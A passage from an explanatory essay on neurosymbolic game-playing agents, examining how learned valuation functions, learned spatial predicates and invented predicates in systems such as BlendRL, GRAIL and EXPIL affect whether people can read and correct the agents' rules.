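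The experiment would be easy to run. Someone could train a BlendRL agent on ordinary Pong with rules that mention only the ball, then have it play LazyEnemy three times: with β fixed at 0, with β fixed at 1, and with the blending module working normally. If the agent wins at 0 and loses at 1, the neural policy has learned the shortcut, and the third score shows how much the shortcut affects the blended agent. None of the three runs requires more training. The same comparison would be a sensible routine check after any edit to a blended agent.

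### Rules that are gone before the agent plays

Another approach uses rules only to guide the neural network's pretraining. *Boosting deep Reinforcement Learning using pretraining with Logical Options* presents H²RL, a system that does this in the same three games. People first choose a set of skills, such as climbing or dealing with enemies, and train a separate neural agent for each one in a modified version of the game. To teach climbing in Kangaroo, they removed the coconuts and gave the agent 20 points for reaching certain positions.

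A blending module then mixes the actions of whichever skill the rules select with those of a new neural policy. The new policy learns while the rules steer the agent towards ladders and divers. After this pretraining, the researchers keep only the new policy and train it further on the ordinary game.

| Game | Pretrained, with rules | Pretrained, rules removed | Trained further without rules | Neural PPO |
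|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kangaroo | 5,148 | 2,754 | 131,842 | 14,592 |
| Seaquest | 2,812 | 1,802 | 4,759 | 3,247 |
| Donkey Kong | 33,690 | 87,780 | 216,793 | 4,536 |

The scaffold seems to change what the agents learn. Neural PPO scored well in Kangaroo but didn't reach the second floor in any of its 30 test runs. The pretrained agent that still had its rules always reached the second floor and reached the fourth in half the runs. After pretraining, two other kinds of neural agent, DQN and C51, reached the fourth floor every time without any rules at play time. The paper doesn't report which floors the agent that trained further reached, so it doesn't directly show whether that agent went back to the monkeys because of the ordinary score. That agent's score is nine times what PPO earned on the bottom floor, which suggests it kept climbing.

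The highest-scoring agents, though, are the least convenient to correct. Only the version in the first column plays with rules that can be edited, and in Kangaroo it scored about 4 per cent as much as the final agent. To correct the final agent through its rules, a person would have to change them and repeat both the pretraining and the further training. The paper sets each training run at 40 million steps. The researchers also warn that a badly designed rule can lock the agent into a flawed strategy that later neural training struggles to override. By then the agent no longer contains the rule, so a person can't fix the problem by deleting it.

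## When a predicate does not mean what its name says

The rule "go up if the oxygen is empty" works only if the valuation function for `is_empty` returns a high number when the tank is low. A person can rewrite every rule sensibly and still get the wrong behaviour, because the agent acts on the predicates' valuations, not their names.

Human experts wrote NUDGE's valuation functions, and GPT-4o wrote BlendRL's, according to Shindo and colleagues. *GRAIL* instead trains small neural networks to compute them, so nobody can find a mistake by reading the code and correct the line responsible, as they could with a written function.

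### Checking the sign

Shindo and colleagues suggest that `is_empty` could be a function such as

$$\text{sigmoid}\left(\frac{x-\alpha}{\gamma}\right) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(x-\alpha)/\gamma}}$$

where $x$ is the oxygen level, from 0 to 100. The valuation is 0.5 at the level $\alpha$, and $\gamma$ sets how quickly it changes around that level. They give no values for either, so suppose $\alpha$ is 20.

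| $\gamma$ | Valuation at oxygen 10 | Valuation at oxygen 40 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.12 | 0.98 |
| −5 | 0.88 | 0.02 |

With $\gamma = 5$, the function measures how full the tank is. The example rule for surfacing has a weight of 0.73, so it would contribute 0.09 when the submarine needs air and 0.72 when it has plenty. A negative $\gamma$ gives the intended meaning. The paper gives this formula only as an example, so the program itself may not have the fault, but the sign is worth checking before editing any rule that uses the predicate.

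Training can't repair a reversed predicate if rule weights have to be positive, as in NUDGE. It would probably lower the rule's weight, since surfacing with a full tank gets little reward. A reader might then see "go up if the oxygen is empty" with a weight near 0, decide the weight is too low and raise it, which would make the submarine surface more often when its tank is full.

### What the printed functions compute

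Shindo and colleagues print some of BlendRL's valuation functions in an appendix. The program that trained the agents may have used different versions, but the printed ones show how much a function's behavior can differ from what its name suggests.

As printed, `close_by` returns the sigmoid of the distance in pixels between two objects. The value is 0.5 when they coincide and more than 0.99 once they are 5 pixels apart, so it is highest for distant objects. The function may be a helper whose result another function reverses. The program must do something different in Kangaroo, because Rößler describes BlendRL's function there as active when a monkey is near the player and on the same floor. But in Seaquest, *GRAIL* plots BlendRL's `close_by_enemy` and finds almost the same value everywhere, which is what the printed code would produce. The blending rule "use the neural policy if an enemy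 is close" would then mean "use the neural policy if an enemy is on the screen".

The printed `full_divers` function takes the sigmoid of 1 divided by the number of free places on the submarine. It returns 1 for a full load of six divers, but 0.73 for five and 0.54 for none. In the earlier example of a submarine with a shark beside it and little oxygen, the logic side scored 0.02. With this function it would score at least 0.54 even with no divers on board, because the blending rule for a full load has a weight of 1.00.

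For `left_of`, the code tests whether the player is to the left of the object and then takes the sigmoid of the answer. A standard sigmoid turns "true" (1) into 0.73 and "false" (0) into 0.5, so a false condition weakens a rule without switching it off. In Donkey Kong, the trained rules for walking right and left to a ladder have weights of 0.47 and 0.18. Suppose `right_of` works the same way and the player is to the right of the ladder. Going left scores 0.18 × 0.73 = 0.13, while going right, away from the ladder, scores 0.47 × 0.5 = 0.24. With valuations of 1 and 0, the same weights would send the player left, towards the ladder.

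The printed `left_of` also tests whether the player and the ladder are on the same level, although its name suggests only direction. Removing `same_floor` from Kangaroo's rule for going right would therefore only remove a duplicate test, contrary to the warning in an earlier section that it could send the agent past its ladder. The same edit would be damaging in the similar-looking climbing rule, because the printed `on_ladder` compares only horizontal positions. Without `same_floor`, the kangaroo would count as being on a ladder whenever it stood directly below or above one on another floor.

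### Changing a threshold

A person can also change an agent's behaviour by editing a valuation function without changing the rules. Suppose the GetOut agent computes `closeby` as $\text{sigmoid}((\alpha - d)/\gamma)$, where $d$ is the distance to the enemy in pixels, $\alpha$ is 20 and $\gamma$ is 5. The table shows the distance at which jumping outscores walking, calculated from this invented function and the learned rule weights.

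| Edit | Walking right to the key | Walking right to the door |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20 pixels | 1 pixel |
| Raise $\alpha$ from 20 to 30 | 30 pixels | 11 pixels |
| Lower $\gamma$ from 5 to 1 | 20 pixels | 16 pixels |
| Lower the weight of the door rule from 0.562 to 0.287 | 20 pixels | 20 pixels |

Raising $\alpha$ makes the agent jump 10 pixels earlier on both walks. Lowering $\gamma$ makes the change from "far" to "close" more abrupt, which removes most of the delay in the jump without changing any rule. Changing the weight of the door rule affects only the walk to that door.

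A threshold edit is convenient when the agent misjudges distance everywhere, but it can also change rules the editor had forgotten. In 3Fishes, `closeby` appears both in `up_to_dodge`, which moves the agent away from a bigger fish, and in `left_to_eat`, which sends it towards any fish on its left. Widening `closeby` would make the agent dodge earlier but also draw it towards dangerous fish from further away. In a blended agent, widening `close_by_monkey` gives the neural policy more control and so weakens every action rule near monkeys.

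A person can keep such an edit local by copying the function under a new name and using the copy in only one rule. BlendRL's Seaquest rules already have separate predicates for nearby enemies and nearby missiles. Rößler argues that even one of these predicates is hard to write by hand. The right moment to react to a missile depends on its path, speed and size, and horizontal distance may matter more than vertical distance. For `on_ladder`, the game's code determines exactly where the kangaroo can start climbing, so a designer without that code has to find that area by trial and error.

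### How GRAIL learns a relation

*GRAIL*, which Rößler co-wrote after the thesis, starts from the observation that the same phrase needs different functions in different games. In Kangaroo, "left of the ladder" has to mean to its left and on the same platform. In Seaquest, a diver can be at any depth. In Skiing, the player should steer by the midpoint between two flags.

The system keeps BlendRL's architecture but replaces each written function for a spatial relation with a neural network. The network receives only the horizontal and vertical offsets between two objects, divided by the width and height of the screen:

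$$v_p\left(\frac{x_1-x_2}{W}, \frac{y_1-y_2}{H}\right) \in [0,1]$$

Each predicate's network has two hidden layers of 64 and 32 units, with about 2,300 trainable parameters in total. It receives the offsets between two objects rather than their absolute positions, so moving both objects by the same amount never changes the result. People or language models still supply the list of predicates and the rules.

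Reward alone often fails to teach the network the intended relation, so a language model provides weak supervision. The researchers' prompt describes the game, the sizes of the objects and the purpose of the predicate, such as being left of a ladder "such that the player can go right to reach the ladder". The model (GPT-4o or Claude 4 Sonnet) answers with a short Python function, called a proxy. During training, the system compares the network's output $v$ with the proxy's output $\hat v$ at 49 × 49 offsets and averages the cross-entropy over all these points and all predicates:

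$$L_{CA} = \text{mean}\big[-\hat v \log v - (1-\hat v)\log(1-v)\big]$$

This alignment loss is added to BlendRL's ordinary training loss:

$$L = L_{BlendRL} + \left(1-\gamma_{CA}\frac{t}{T}\right) c_{CA}\, L_{CA}$$

Here $t$ is the current training step, $T$ is the total number of steps and $c_{CA}$ is the proxy's initial weight. With $\gamma_{CA} = 1$, the weight falls linearly to zero, so by the end of training the network is free to depart from the proxy. If $c_{CA}$ is 0.3, for example, the weight is 0.15 halfway through.

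Learning the predicates and the rule weights together would be circular, because a rule's usefulness depends on what its predicates mean, and the predicates receive a training signal only through the rules. The researchers therefore fix the rule weights while the logic policy trains alone for 10 million steps, with no enemies and a reward only for reaching the main goal. They then freeze its predicates and train the blending module's predicates in the full game for the remaining 60 million steps.

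### Scores against written functions

The table gives average returns for the logic policy alone in the simplified games. Higher is better, so the best Skiing scores are those closest to zero.

| Source of the valuation functions | Kangaroo | Seaquest | Skiing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written by experts | 3683 ± 29 | 983 ± 93 | not tested |
| Written by GPT-4o | 1112 ± 40 | 783 ± 63 | −5171 ± 124 |
| Written by Claude | 910 ± 63 | 559 ± 46 | −5388 ± 60 |
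| Learned from reward only | 1280 ± 372 | 953 ± 14 | −5086 ± 128 |
| Learned with GPT-4o's proxies | 3540 ± 131 | 874 ± 40 | −5253 ± 95 |
| Learned with Claude's proxies | 3625 ± 36 | 981 ± 162 | −5021 ± 22 |

In Kangaroo, neither the language models' proxy functions nor reward alone worked well, but together they came close to the expert functions. In the other two games, the proxies added little, and learning with GPT-4o's proxies scored lower on average than learning from reward alone. The paper's statement that GRAIL "consistently matches or outperforms all baselines" is therefore too strong. Each average covers only three training runs, and the researchers report the best of four settings for $c_{CA}$.

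The "expert" row also makes it unclear who wrote BlendRL's valuation functions. Shindo and colleagues wrote that GPT-4o generated them, while *GRAIL* calls the same functions hand-crafted and shows that GPT-4o's own functions score less than a third as much in Kangaroo. Perhaps people corrected GPT-4o's functions before training BlendRL, since Rößler notes that experts may need to refine such functions. If so, generating valuation functions with a language model still requires someone who can check them.

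Rößler had also concluded that learned concepts beat expert ones in Seaquest by about 15 per cent. That comparison used a score of 863 for the expert functions. The later paper reports a score of 983 for them, which eliminates the advantage.

Results were mixed in the full games, which had enemies and used a neural policy. A goal means reaching the joey in Kangaroo or rescuing all six divers in Seaquest.

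| Agent | Kangaroo: return | Kangaroo: goals per episode | Seaquest: return | Seaquest: goals per episode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural PPO | 2589 | 0.65 | 2216 | 0 |
| BlendRL with expert functions | 5925 | 3.48 | 4706 | 0 |
| GRAIL with GPT-4o's proxies | 4993 | 0.66 | 334 | 1.05 |
| GRAIL with Claude's proxies | 8155 | 0.79 | 868 | 0.87 |

*GRAIL* credits the learned concepts with the rescues in Seaquest. In the thesis, Rößler discusses the same figures but calls the logic policy's contribution "rather insignificant", because training had pushed the weights of most blending rules that favour it close to zero. The thesis is more convincing, since a logic policy that is almost unused can hardly explain the rescues. The rescues also varied widely between runs, with standard deviations of 0.66 and 0.98.

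### Concept misalignment

*GRAIL* uses the term "concept misalignment" for cases where an agent learns systematically wrong spatial relations but still earns a reasonable return. In the typical example, from Kangaroo, `on_ladder` can come to refer to the wrong ladder.

Rößler explains how this happens. The climbing rule applies if the player is on *any* ladder, so the soft-or combines the valuations for all three ladders. Suppose the kangaroo is standing on the third ladder, climbs, and later earns a reward. Training should make climbing more likely in this state, which it can do by raising the valuation for any of the three. Most of the training signal goes to the ladder that already has the highest valuation, so an accidental early preference for the wrong ladder grows.

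The agent can correct this mistake if it sees other states where the kangaroo is at the same offset from the first ladder but climbing doesn't help. It can then learn that the offset doesn't mean "on a ladder". But Kangaroo's ladders never move, so the agent may see too few such states. In Seaquest, the submarine moves freely and the number of divers changes, which probably explains why the agent learned mostly sensible relations from reward alone.

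Without the proxies, all three of Rößler's Kangaroo agents learned the wrong relations. For example, `on_ladder` came to refer to a ladder two floors up, or one at the other end of the next floor. The agents could still reach the joey from the top floor, and one could from the middle floor, so their scores alone would not have revealed what the predicate meant.

Proxies reduce the problem only if they have enough influence. When that influence was constant, agents with $c_{CA}$ at 0.1 or below still confused ladders, while those at 1.0 copied the proxies' mistakes. A value of 0.3 worked best. Letting the influence fade made the exact value matter less.

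The researchers identify misalignment by looking at heatmaps of the learned valuations, and they don't report how often it occurs. The alignment loss can't measure misalignment, because it gives the distance from the language model's function, which may itself be wrong. In Kangaroo, the agents reached more goals as this loss rose.

People judging heatmaps by eye can also disagree. In the full Seaquest game, the learned `close_by_enemy` is active far to the left and right of an enemy. *GRAIL* describes this as a sensible adaptation to enemies that enter from the sides. Rößler says the active area covers almost the whole scene, so the neural policy takes over even when an enemy is far away. Rößler's reading is more useful to someone editing the blending rules, because they would not expect a rule with the condition "an enemy is close" to apply across most of the screen.

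In Kangaroo, the learned `close_by_monkey` predicate also doesn't match its name, and the cause is clearer. It is active even when the monkey is one floor above and can't attack. The agent had learned to wait at the far right for monkeys to climb down, then punch them for points. The predicate keeps the neural policy in control during the wait, so its meaning now includes this shortcut.

### Editing rules that use learned predicates

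Neither the paper nor the thesis edits a rule after learning its predicates, but their findings are enough to predict what some edits would do. Rößler's climbing rule for Kangaroo contains only `on_ladder(player,Ladder)`, and someone might add `same_floor(player,Ladder)` to make it more precise. If `on_ladder` has come to mean "on the ladder two floors above", no ladder satisfies both conditions, and the kangaroo stops climbing.

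Adding the same condition *before* training could prevent the fault. If `same_floor` is a reliable written function, it multiplies the valuation for every ladder on another floor by 0, so those ladders receive no training signal and `on_ladder` has to learn from the right one. The rules in *GRAIL* contain such a condition and those in the thesis don't, but neither work tests how much it helps.

A learned predicate can also contain a priority that its name doesn't show. In Seaquest, Rößler's agent with Claude's proxies learned lower valuations for `left_of_diver` than for `right_of_diver`, so it tended to go left when it was between two divers. The rule weights were fixed, so comparing them would not have revealed this preference. Anyone who reused `left_of_diver` in a new rule would weaken that rule without knowing why. Rößler suspects that the low valuations may have come from Claude's proxy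 by coincidence, since the agent with GPT-4o's proxies didn't have them.

In Skiing, the learned predicate `left_of_flag` is active when the player is to the left of a flag and has not yet reached it. This suits the existing steering rules, but a new rule that used the predicate to detect that the player had passed a gate on the wrong side would hardly ever apply.

A learned "left of" can therefore support predictions about a rewritten rule only after someone has checked what it computes. The best evidence for learned predicates comes from Kangaroo, where the best run's heatmaps follow the platforms closely and the logic policy reached the joey as often as it did with expert functions. This shows that the predicates work in the rules they were trained with. To test whether they also work in new rules, someone would have to edit a rule, predict from its wording how the agent's behaviour will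 change, and then have the agent play the game.

### Plotting a predicate before using it

The simplest check is to plot the valuation and compare the plot with the predicate's name. For `left_of_ladder`, a person can fix the ladder's position, compute the valuation for every player position on the screen and draw the platforms on top. The plot should be bright to the left of the ladder on its own floor and dark everywhere else. Sketching the expected area first helps, because almost any pattern can seem reasonable once someone has seen it. For `is_empty`, a line plot over oxygen levels from 0 to 100 is enough, and would show a reversed sign immediately.

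Rößler points out that a learned concept is an opaque network, so people can't inspect or modify it as they can a rule. Its 2,300 weights are opaque, but the network has only two inputs, so a single heatmap can show its output for every pair of inputs. If the network also received speeds and sizes, one heatmap would no longer be enough, because each combination of speeds and sizes would need its own.

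A heatmap can also provide an accuracy score, which *GRAIL* lacks. At each of the 49 × 49 offsets, a person can mark whether the name should apply, then count how often the valuation falls on the correct side of 0.5. Offsets from recorded games need a separate count, because a function can be right over most of the screen and wrong on the one floor where the agent spends its time. Grid points are about 6 pixels apart horizontally and 8 vertically in these games, and a ladder in Kangaroo is only 8 pixels wide, so `on_ladder` needs a finer grid.

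In a game with several similar objects, it is also worth recording which object gives a rule its score. If the kangaroo is on the bottom ladder but the climbing rule gets its score from the top one, the predicate is misaligned even though the move is correct.

When the plot shows a fault, a person can replace the learned network with a hand-written function, because the rules need only a number between 0 and 1. They can also correct the proxy and retrain with a larger $c_{CA}$ and no fading. Either way, every rule that uses the predicate needs retesting, even if it seemed to work, because a rule trained with "two floors above" may have depended on the mistake.

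## Invented predicates and whether they block correction

Some learners invent their own predicates because a fixed vocabulary cannot express every condition that turns out to be useful. They give these predicates labels such as `pred1` or `InvP1`, which, unlike even a misleading name such as `is_empty`, give a person nothing to check. The only way to find out what an invented predicate means is to study its definition.

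Gentili, Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *Predicate Renaming via Large Language Models*, give a simple example. A learner that knows only `mother` and `father` has to define `grandparent`. It invents a predicate `inv`, with one rule for mothers and one for fathers, and can then write:

```
grandparent(A,B) :- inv(A,C), inv(C,B).
```

The invented predicate `inv` means "parent". Without it, the learner would need four rules for `grandparent`, one for each combination of mothers and fathers.

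Delfosse and colleagues kept predicate invention out of NUDGE so that people could read its policies. They argue that learners that build rules from templates, such as Jiang and Luo's, inevitably produce predicates that have no specific interpretation. But a hand-written vocabulary limits what NUDGE can express, and they suggest predicate invention as a future extension. A year later, all four worked with Jingyuan Sha on EXPIL, a system that invents predicates so that people have to supply fewer.

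*From Black Box to Executable Logic* (2026) rewrites neural policies as logic programs. Like NUDGE, it uses a hand-chosen vocabulary, and its search cannot create a predicate that is missing from it. The paper suggests predicate invention as the remedy. It also suggests that a language model could propose predicates and rules, and that only those that improve the return would be kept.

### A block-stacking policy with four invented predicates

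Jiang and Luo print the policy their system learned for stacking four blocks into one column. The agent starts with three predicates: `on(X,Y)` means X is directly on Y, `top(X)` means X is the top block of a column, and `isFloor(X)` means X is the floor. The action `move(X,Y)` puts X on Y. The learner invented the other predicates in the policy.

```
0.964: pred1(X,Y) :- on(X,Z), top(Y).
0.970: pred2(X)   :- on(X,Y), isFloor(Y).
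0.923: pred4(X,Y) :- pred2(X), pred1(Y,X).
0.960: pred3(X)   :- on(X,Y), pred1(Y,X).
0.903: move(X,Y)  :- pred3(Y), pred4(X,Y).
```

The last rule is unreadable on its own, but a person can work out its meaning by unfolding it, which means replacing each invented predicate by its definition. Variables that occur only in the body of a definition need new names each time, so that they don't get mixed up with variables already in the rule. Replacing `pred3(Y)` gives:

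```
move(X,Y) :- on(Y,V), pred1(V,Y), pred4(X,Y).
```

Replacing `pred4(X,Y)`, and then the `pred2(X)` that it contains, gives:

```
move(X,Y) :- on(Y,V), pred1(V,Y), on(X,F), isFloor(F), pred1(Y,X).
```

The remaining two atoms both use `pred1`. The definition turns `pred1(V,Y)` into `on(V,W), top(Y)` and `pred1(Y,X)` into `on(Y,Z), top(X)`. The atom `on(Y,Z)` only repeats that Y is on something, so it can go. This leaves:

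```
move(X,Y) :- top(X), on(X,F), isFloor(F), top(Y), on(Y,V), on(V,W).
```

X is a clear block on the floor. Y is also clear, and it is on V, which must be a block because it is on something. The rule means "move a clear block from the floor to the top of a column at least two blocks high".

Jiang and Luo give the same reading but say that `pred1` has no meaningful interpretation. It combines a condition on one object with an unrelated condition on another. Every rule in the policy has exactly two conditions, so the learner had to split a rule with six conditions across several predicates. `pred1` is probably a by-product of this format and doesn't correspond to any concept about blocks.

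Unfolding also shows how strongly the agent prefers a move. If the program multiplies valuations within a body, as NUDGE does, the weight of the unfolded rule is the product of all the weights used on the way, with that of `pred1` counted twice:

$$0.903 \times 0.960 \times 0.923 \times 0.970 \times 0.964^2 \approx 0.72$$

Someone who looked only at the `move` rule would expect 0.903. If these valuations add up to less than 1, the program uses them directly as probabilities and divides the remainder equally among all 25 possible moves. If they add up to more than 1, it scales them down.

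This is enough to estimate the agent's score. Training starts with all four blocks on the floor, where the rule doesn't apply and the agent moves at random. Twelve of the 25 moves put one block on another, so the first useful move takes about 2.1 attempts. The second is almost certain to succeed on the first attempt, because two moves with a valuation of 0.72 are available. The last has a probability of about 0.73, so it takes about 1.4 attempts. That makes about 4.5 attempts in total, each with a penalty of 0.02, which gives a return of about 0.91. Jiang and Luo report an average return of 0.910, out of a possible 0.940. The unfolded rule therefore seems to account for nearly all of the agent's behaviour, even though it contains a meaningless predicate.

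The policy also works outside its training conditions. With seven blocks, it averaged 0.828 out of a possible 0.880. A small neural network reached the maximum of 0.940 in training but scored −0.980 in all five variants, including one that only swapped two of the blocks on the floor.

### Editing a definition that two rules share

Both `pred3` and `pred4` use `pred1`, so a change to `pred1` affects two conditions. The atom `top(Y)` inside `pred1` ensures that the target is clear in `pred3` and that the block to be moved is clear in `pred4`.

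Suppose the blocks differ in width and someone wants the agent to build only on wide blocks. They write a valuation function for a new predicate `wide` and add `wide(Y)` to the definition of `pred1`, next to `top(Y)`. The target now has to be wide, but so does the block to be moved, so the agent can't use this rule to pick up a narrow block.

Copying the definition under a new name before changing it avoids the problem:

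```
0.964: pred5(X,Y) :- on(X,Z), top(Y), wide(Y).
0.960: pred3(X)   :- on(X,Y), pred5(Y,X).
```

`pred4` still uses the old `pred1`, so the agent can move blocks of any width. Unfolding `pred1` inside `pred3` and editing the result would work just as well, as long as the person gives the new rule the product of the two weights, 0.925. It's worth searching the policy for every rule that uses the predicate before making either edit.

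An invented predicate can also conceal a duplicate. In the cliff-walking task, the agent crosses a grid from the bottom left corner to the bottom right without stepping off the cliff between them. Two of its rules make it go down:

```
0.561: down()  :- pred(X), last(X).
0.411: down()  :- current(X,Y), last(X).
0.988: pred(X) :- zero(Y), current(X,Z).
```

`current(X,Y)` gives the agent's column and row, and `last(X)` means that X is the highest number on the grid. The atom `zero(Y)` is always satisfied, because Y can be 0, so `pred(X)` just means that the agent is in column X. Both rules therefore mean "go down in the last column". Someone who deleted only the readable rule would leave more than half of the behaviour's weight in place.

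The same policy's rule for going right has a flaw that is easier to repair. The rule applies in every row above the bottom one, so the agent sometimes bumps into the right-hand wall. Adding `succ(X,W)`, which means W is the number after X, restricts the rule to columns that have another column to their right. This correction needs no new predicate and doesn't involve the invented one.

### Building predicates from distances and directions

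*EXPIL* (Sha, Shindo and colleagues, 2024) starts with general physical concepts instead of predicates written for each game. People supply two functions, which give the distance between two objects and the direction from one to the other, and the predicate `NotExist`, which is true when an object is absent. EXPIL divides distance and direction into small ranges and turns each range into a candidate predicate. For example, `Dist_[0.04,0.05)(enemy,player)` is true when the distance between the enemy and the player is at least 4 per cent and less than 5 per cent of the maximum.

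For GetOut, this produces more than 800 candidates, most of them useless. To choose among them, EXPIL records a trained agent and randomly selects 800 states for each action. For an action $a$, let $S_a^+$ be the states in which the agent took $a$ and $S_a^-$ the states in which it did something else. EXPIL gives each candidate condition $e$ two scores:

$$\text{necessity} = \frac{1}{|S_a^+|}\sum_{s \in S_a^+} r_e(s), \qquad \text{sufficiency} = \frac{1}{|S_a^-|}\sum_{s \in S_a^-} \big(1-r_e(s)\big)$$

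Here $r_e(s)$ is the degree to which the condition holds in state $s$. Necessity is high if the condition usually holds when the agent takes the action, and sufficiency is high if it rarely holds otherwise. A narrow range rarely holds at all, so it usually has high sufficiency and low necessity. In GetOut, only 0.9 to 1.7 per cent of the candidates, depending on the action, had a necessity above 0.1.

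Like NUDGE, EXPIL then finds rules by beam search, but it starts from rules with an empty body, so nobody has to specify beforehand that jumping is related to enemies.

Single ranges are too narrow to be useful on their own, so EXPIL also combines them with "or". Ten rules already have 1,013 combinations of two or more, and a larger set has too many to test. EXPIL therefore groups rules about the same objects and the same relation. From each group, it repeatedly removes the range that lowers sufficiency most, until sufficiency reaches a set threshold. Sha and colleagues call the result a sufficiency predicate.

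The table illustrates the procedure with invented numbers for jumping.

| Distance to the enemy | Share of jump states | Share of other states |
|---|---|---|
| 0.03–0.04 | 5% | 8% |
| 0.04–0.05 | 20% | 2% |
| 0.05–0.06 | 25% | 3% |
| 0.06–0.07 | 20% | 3% |
| 0.07–0.08 | 15% | 4% |
| 0.08–0.09 | 5% | 10% |

The ranges don't overlap, so their shares can be added. All six together have a necessity of 0.90 and a sufficiency of 0.70. Removing the last range gives 0.85 and 0.80, and then removing the first gives 0.80 and 0.88. With a threshold of 0.85, EXPIL would stop there and keep the four ranges from 0.04 to 0.08.

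The term "sufficiency" is too strong for what the score measures. GetOut has three actions in this experiment, so the sample has 800 jump states and 1,600 others. The predicate in the example holds in 640 of the jump states and 192 of the others, so the agent jumped in 77 per cent of the sampled states where the predicate holds. If the agent jumps in only 5 per cent of frames in ordinary play, the figure drops to 26 per cent, and a person who took the predicate as a sufficient reason to jump would be wrong most of the time.

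Both scores, like NUDGE's rule score, can favour a condition that reproduces the trained agent's shortcut. EXPIL generates distances and directions automatically, so a person would have to remove the enemy paddle from the list of objects to keep the Pong shortcut out.

### What EXPIL gains and what it costs the reader

After choosing the rules, EXPIL trains their weights with the same actor-critic method as NUDGE. The table shows average scores and the size of the resulting policies.

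| Game | Random play | Neural PPO | NUDGE without task-specific predicates | EXPIL | Human | Invented predicates used | Rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GetOut | −22.5 | 3.8 | −26.1 | 13.7 | 13.5 | 11 | 27 |
| Loot | 0.6 | 4.5 | −0.2 | 4.3 | 5.7 | 38 | 101 |
| 3Fishes | −0.7 | −0.4 | −0.5 | 0.4 | 2.5 | 25 | 59 |

Sha and colleagues conclude that EXPIL outperforms both neural agents and NUDGE, but the neural agent scored slightly higher in Loot, and the table gives no measure of variation. The comparison with NUDGE mainly shows that NUDGE fails when it isn't given predicates, because it can't create them. With predicates written by people, NUDGE scored 17.86 in GetOut, 5.66 in Loot and 0.05 in 3Fishes in its own paper. If the games are the same in both papers, EXPIL achieves most of those scores in two games and slightly exceeds the third.

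That is a good result for a system with so little human input, but the paper's claim of "zero background knowledge" is too strong. People still supplied the distance and direction functions, `NotExist`, the identity of every object and the widths of the ranges.

The drawback is a much longer policy. NUDGE's printed policies have five rules for GetOut, eight for Loot and five for 3Fishes. EXPIL's Loot policy has 101 rules for a reader to compare, each with a learned weight. Sha and colleagues acknowledge that when several rules apply, these weights determine the action without providing a logical reason for it.

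### What it takes to correct a learned jump rule

Sha and colleagues print one sufficiency predicate for GetOut, `InvP1`, and four jump rules that use it. Four rules define `InvP1`, and the first is:

```
InvP1(X) :- Dist_[0.04,0.05)(enemy,player,X).
```

The other three differ only in the range, and together they extend it to 0.08. The second jump rule is:

```
Jump(X) :- InvP1(X), Dir_[4,8)(enemy,player,X).
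```

The table shows what each jump rule requires in addition to `InvP1`.

| Jump rule | Key | Direction of the enemy | Direction of the door |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | `NotExist(key,X)` | `Dir_[0,4)` | Any |
| Second | Any | `Dir_[4,8)` | Any |
| Third | `NotExist(key,X)` | Any | `Dir_[184,188)` |
| Fourth | Any | `Dir_[184,188)` | `Dir_[184,188)` |

`InvP1` is easy to understand despite its name. It means the enemy is between 4 and 8 per cent of the maximum distance away, which Sha and colleagues interpret as a safe distance for jumping. `NotExist(key,X)` presumably means the agent has already picked up the key. The directions are angles in ranges of 4 degrees, and a person would have to check the code to learn which way 0 and 184 degrees point.

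Suppose the agent jumps too late, and someone wants it to jump from a distance of 0.10. The obvious edit is to add two rules to `InvP1`, one for 0.08–0.09 and one for 0.09–0.10. Sharing the predicate is convenient here because the edit applies to all four jump rules.

The edit may still have little effect, because the angle between two objects can change with the distance between them. If the enemy's centre is 0.0056 higher than the player's on the same scale, the angle is 8 degrees at a distance of 0.04 and 4 degrees at 0.08, so `Dir_[4,8)` nearly repeats `InvP1`. At 0.10, the angle is only 3.2 degrees, so the rule with `Dir_[4,8)` doesn't apply, and the rule with `Dir_[0,4)` applies only if the key is gone. The edited agent would therefore jump earlier at an enemy on that side only after it has the key.

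To fix this, the person also has to widen the direction condition. Replacing `Dir_[4,8)` with a hand-written `on_right` or `on_left` would be simpler than adding rules for more angles, since half a circle contains 45 ranges of 4 degrees. Doing so would bring back the kind of predicate EXPIL was meant to make unnecessary, but only where a correction needs it.

The third jump rule checks the direction of the door but not of the enemy, so the agent may jump when the enemy is behind it. A person can prevent this by adding a condition on the enemy's direction to that rule, without changing `InvP1`.

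### What renaming and unfolding can fix

These examples involve three obstacles. A predicate may have no meaningful name, its definition may be spread over several rules, or the vocabulary may be too poor to express the correction.

| Obstacle | Renaming | Unfolding |
|---|---|---|
| No meaningful name | Removes it if the new name is accurate | Removes it, because the predicate disappears |
| Definition spread over several rules | No effect | Removes it, but may produce many more rules |
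| Vocabulary too poor for the correction | No effect | No effect |

Renaming `InvP1` to `enemy_at_jumping_distance` would make all four jump rules easier to read without changing the agent's behavior. Gentili and colleagues propose using language models to suggest such names, because unnamed predicates make programs harder to debug and a suitable expert is often unavailable. They conclude from tests on hand-written rules that the models have potential, but they didn't test the rules of a game-playing agent. They also warn that the same prompt can produce different names. A person should therefore check each suggestion against the predicate's definition, since a wrong name could mislead readers as badly as `up_to_eat` does in 3Fishes.

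Unfolding is more reliable because it uses only the definitions, but it makes the policy longer. `InvP1` has four rules, so unfolding it turns the four jump rules into sixteen. A rule that uses a predicate three times becomes eight rules if that predicate has two definitions. A recursive predicate, which appears in its own definition, can be unfolded forever. In long policies, it's more practical to unfold only the rule that needs correcting.

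Some invented predicates have no logical definition to unfold. For complex inputs such as images, Baugh and colleagues can place a neural network in front of their rule learner. The network's outputs act as invented predicates, and an extra term in the training loss pushes each one towards 1 (true) or −1 (false). A person can trace the rules back to these outputs but no further. The learned predicates in *GRAIL* are also neural networks, but each has an intended meaning that a person can compare with a plot.

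Jiang and Luo's stacking policy shows the problem of a poor vocabulary. The agent moves at random when all the blocks are on the floor, and someone might add a rule for putting one single block on another:

```
move(X,Y) :- top(X), on(X,F), isFloor(F), top(Y), on(Y,F).
```

The new rule helps with the first move but can spoil the second. If there is already a column of two blocks and two single blocks remain, the rule also allows the agent to put one single block on the other. That leaves two columns of two, where neither rule applies. The new rule should apply only when no column exists, but the language has no negation, so a rule's conditions can't require that certain blocks are absent.

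Giving the new rule a weight of 0.1 would reduce the problem, but the agent would still make the wrong second move about one time in nine. A better solution is to write a valuation function for a new predicate such as `no_column`, which renaming or unfolding could not supply.

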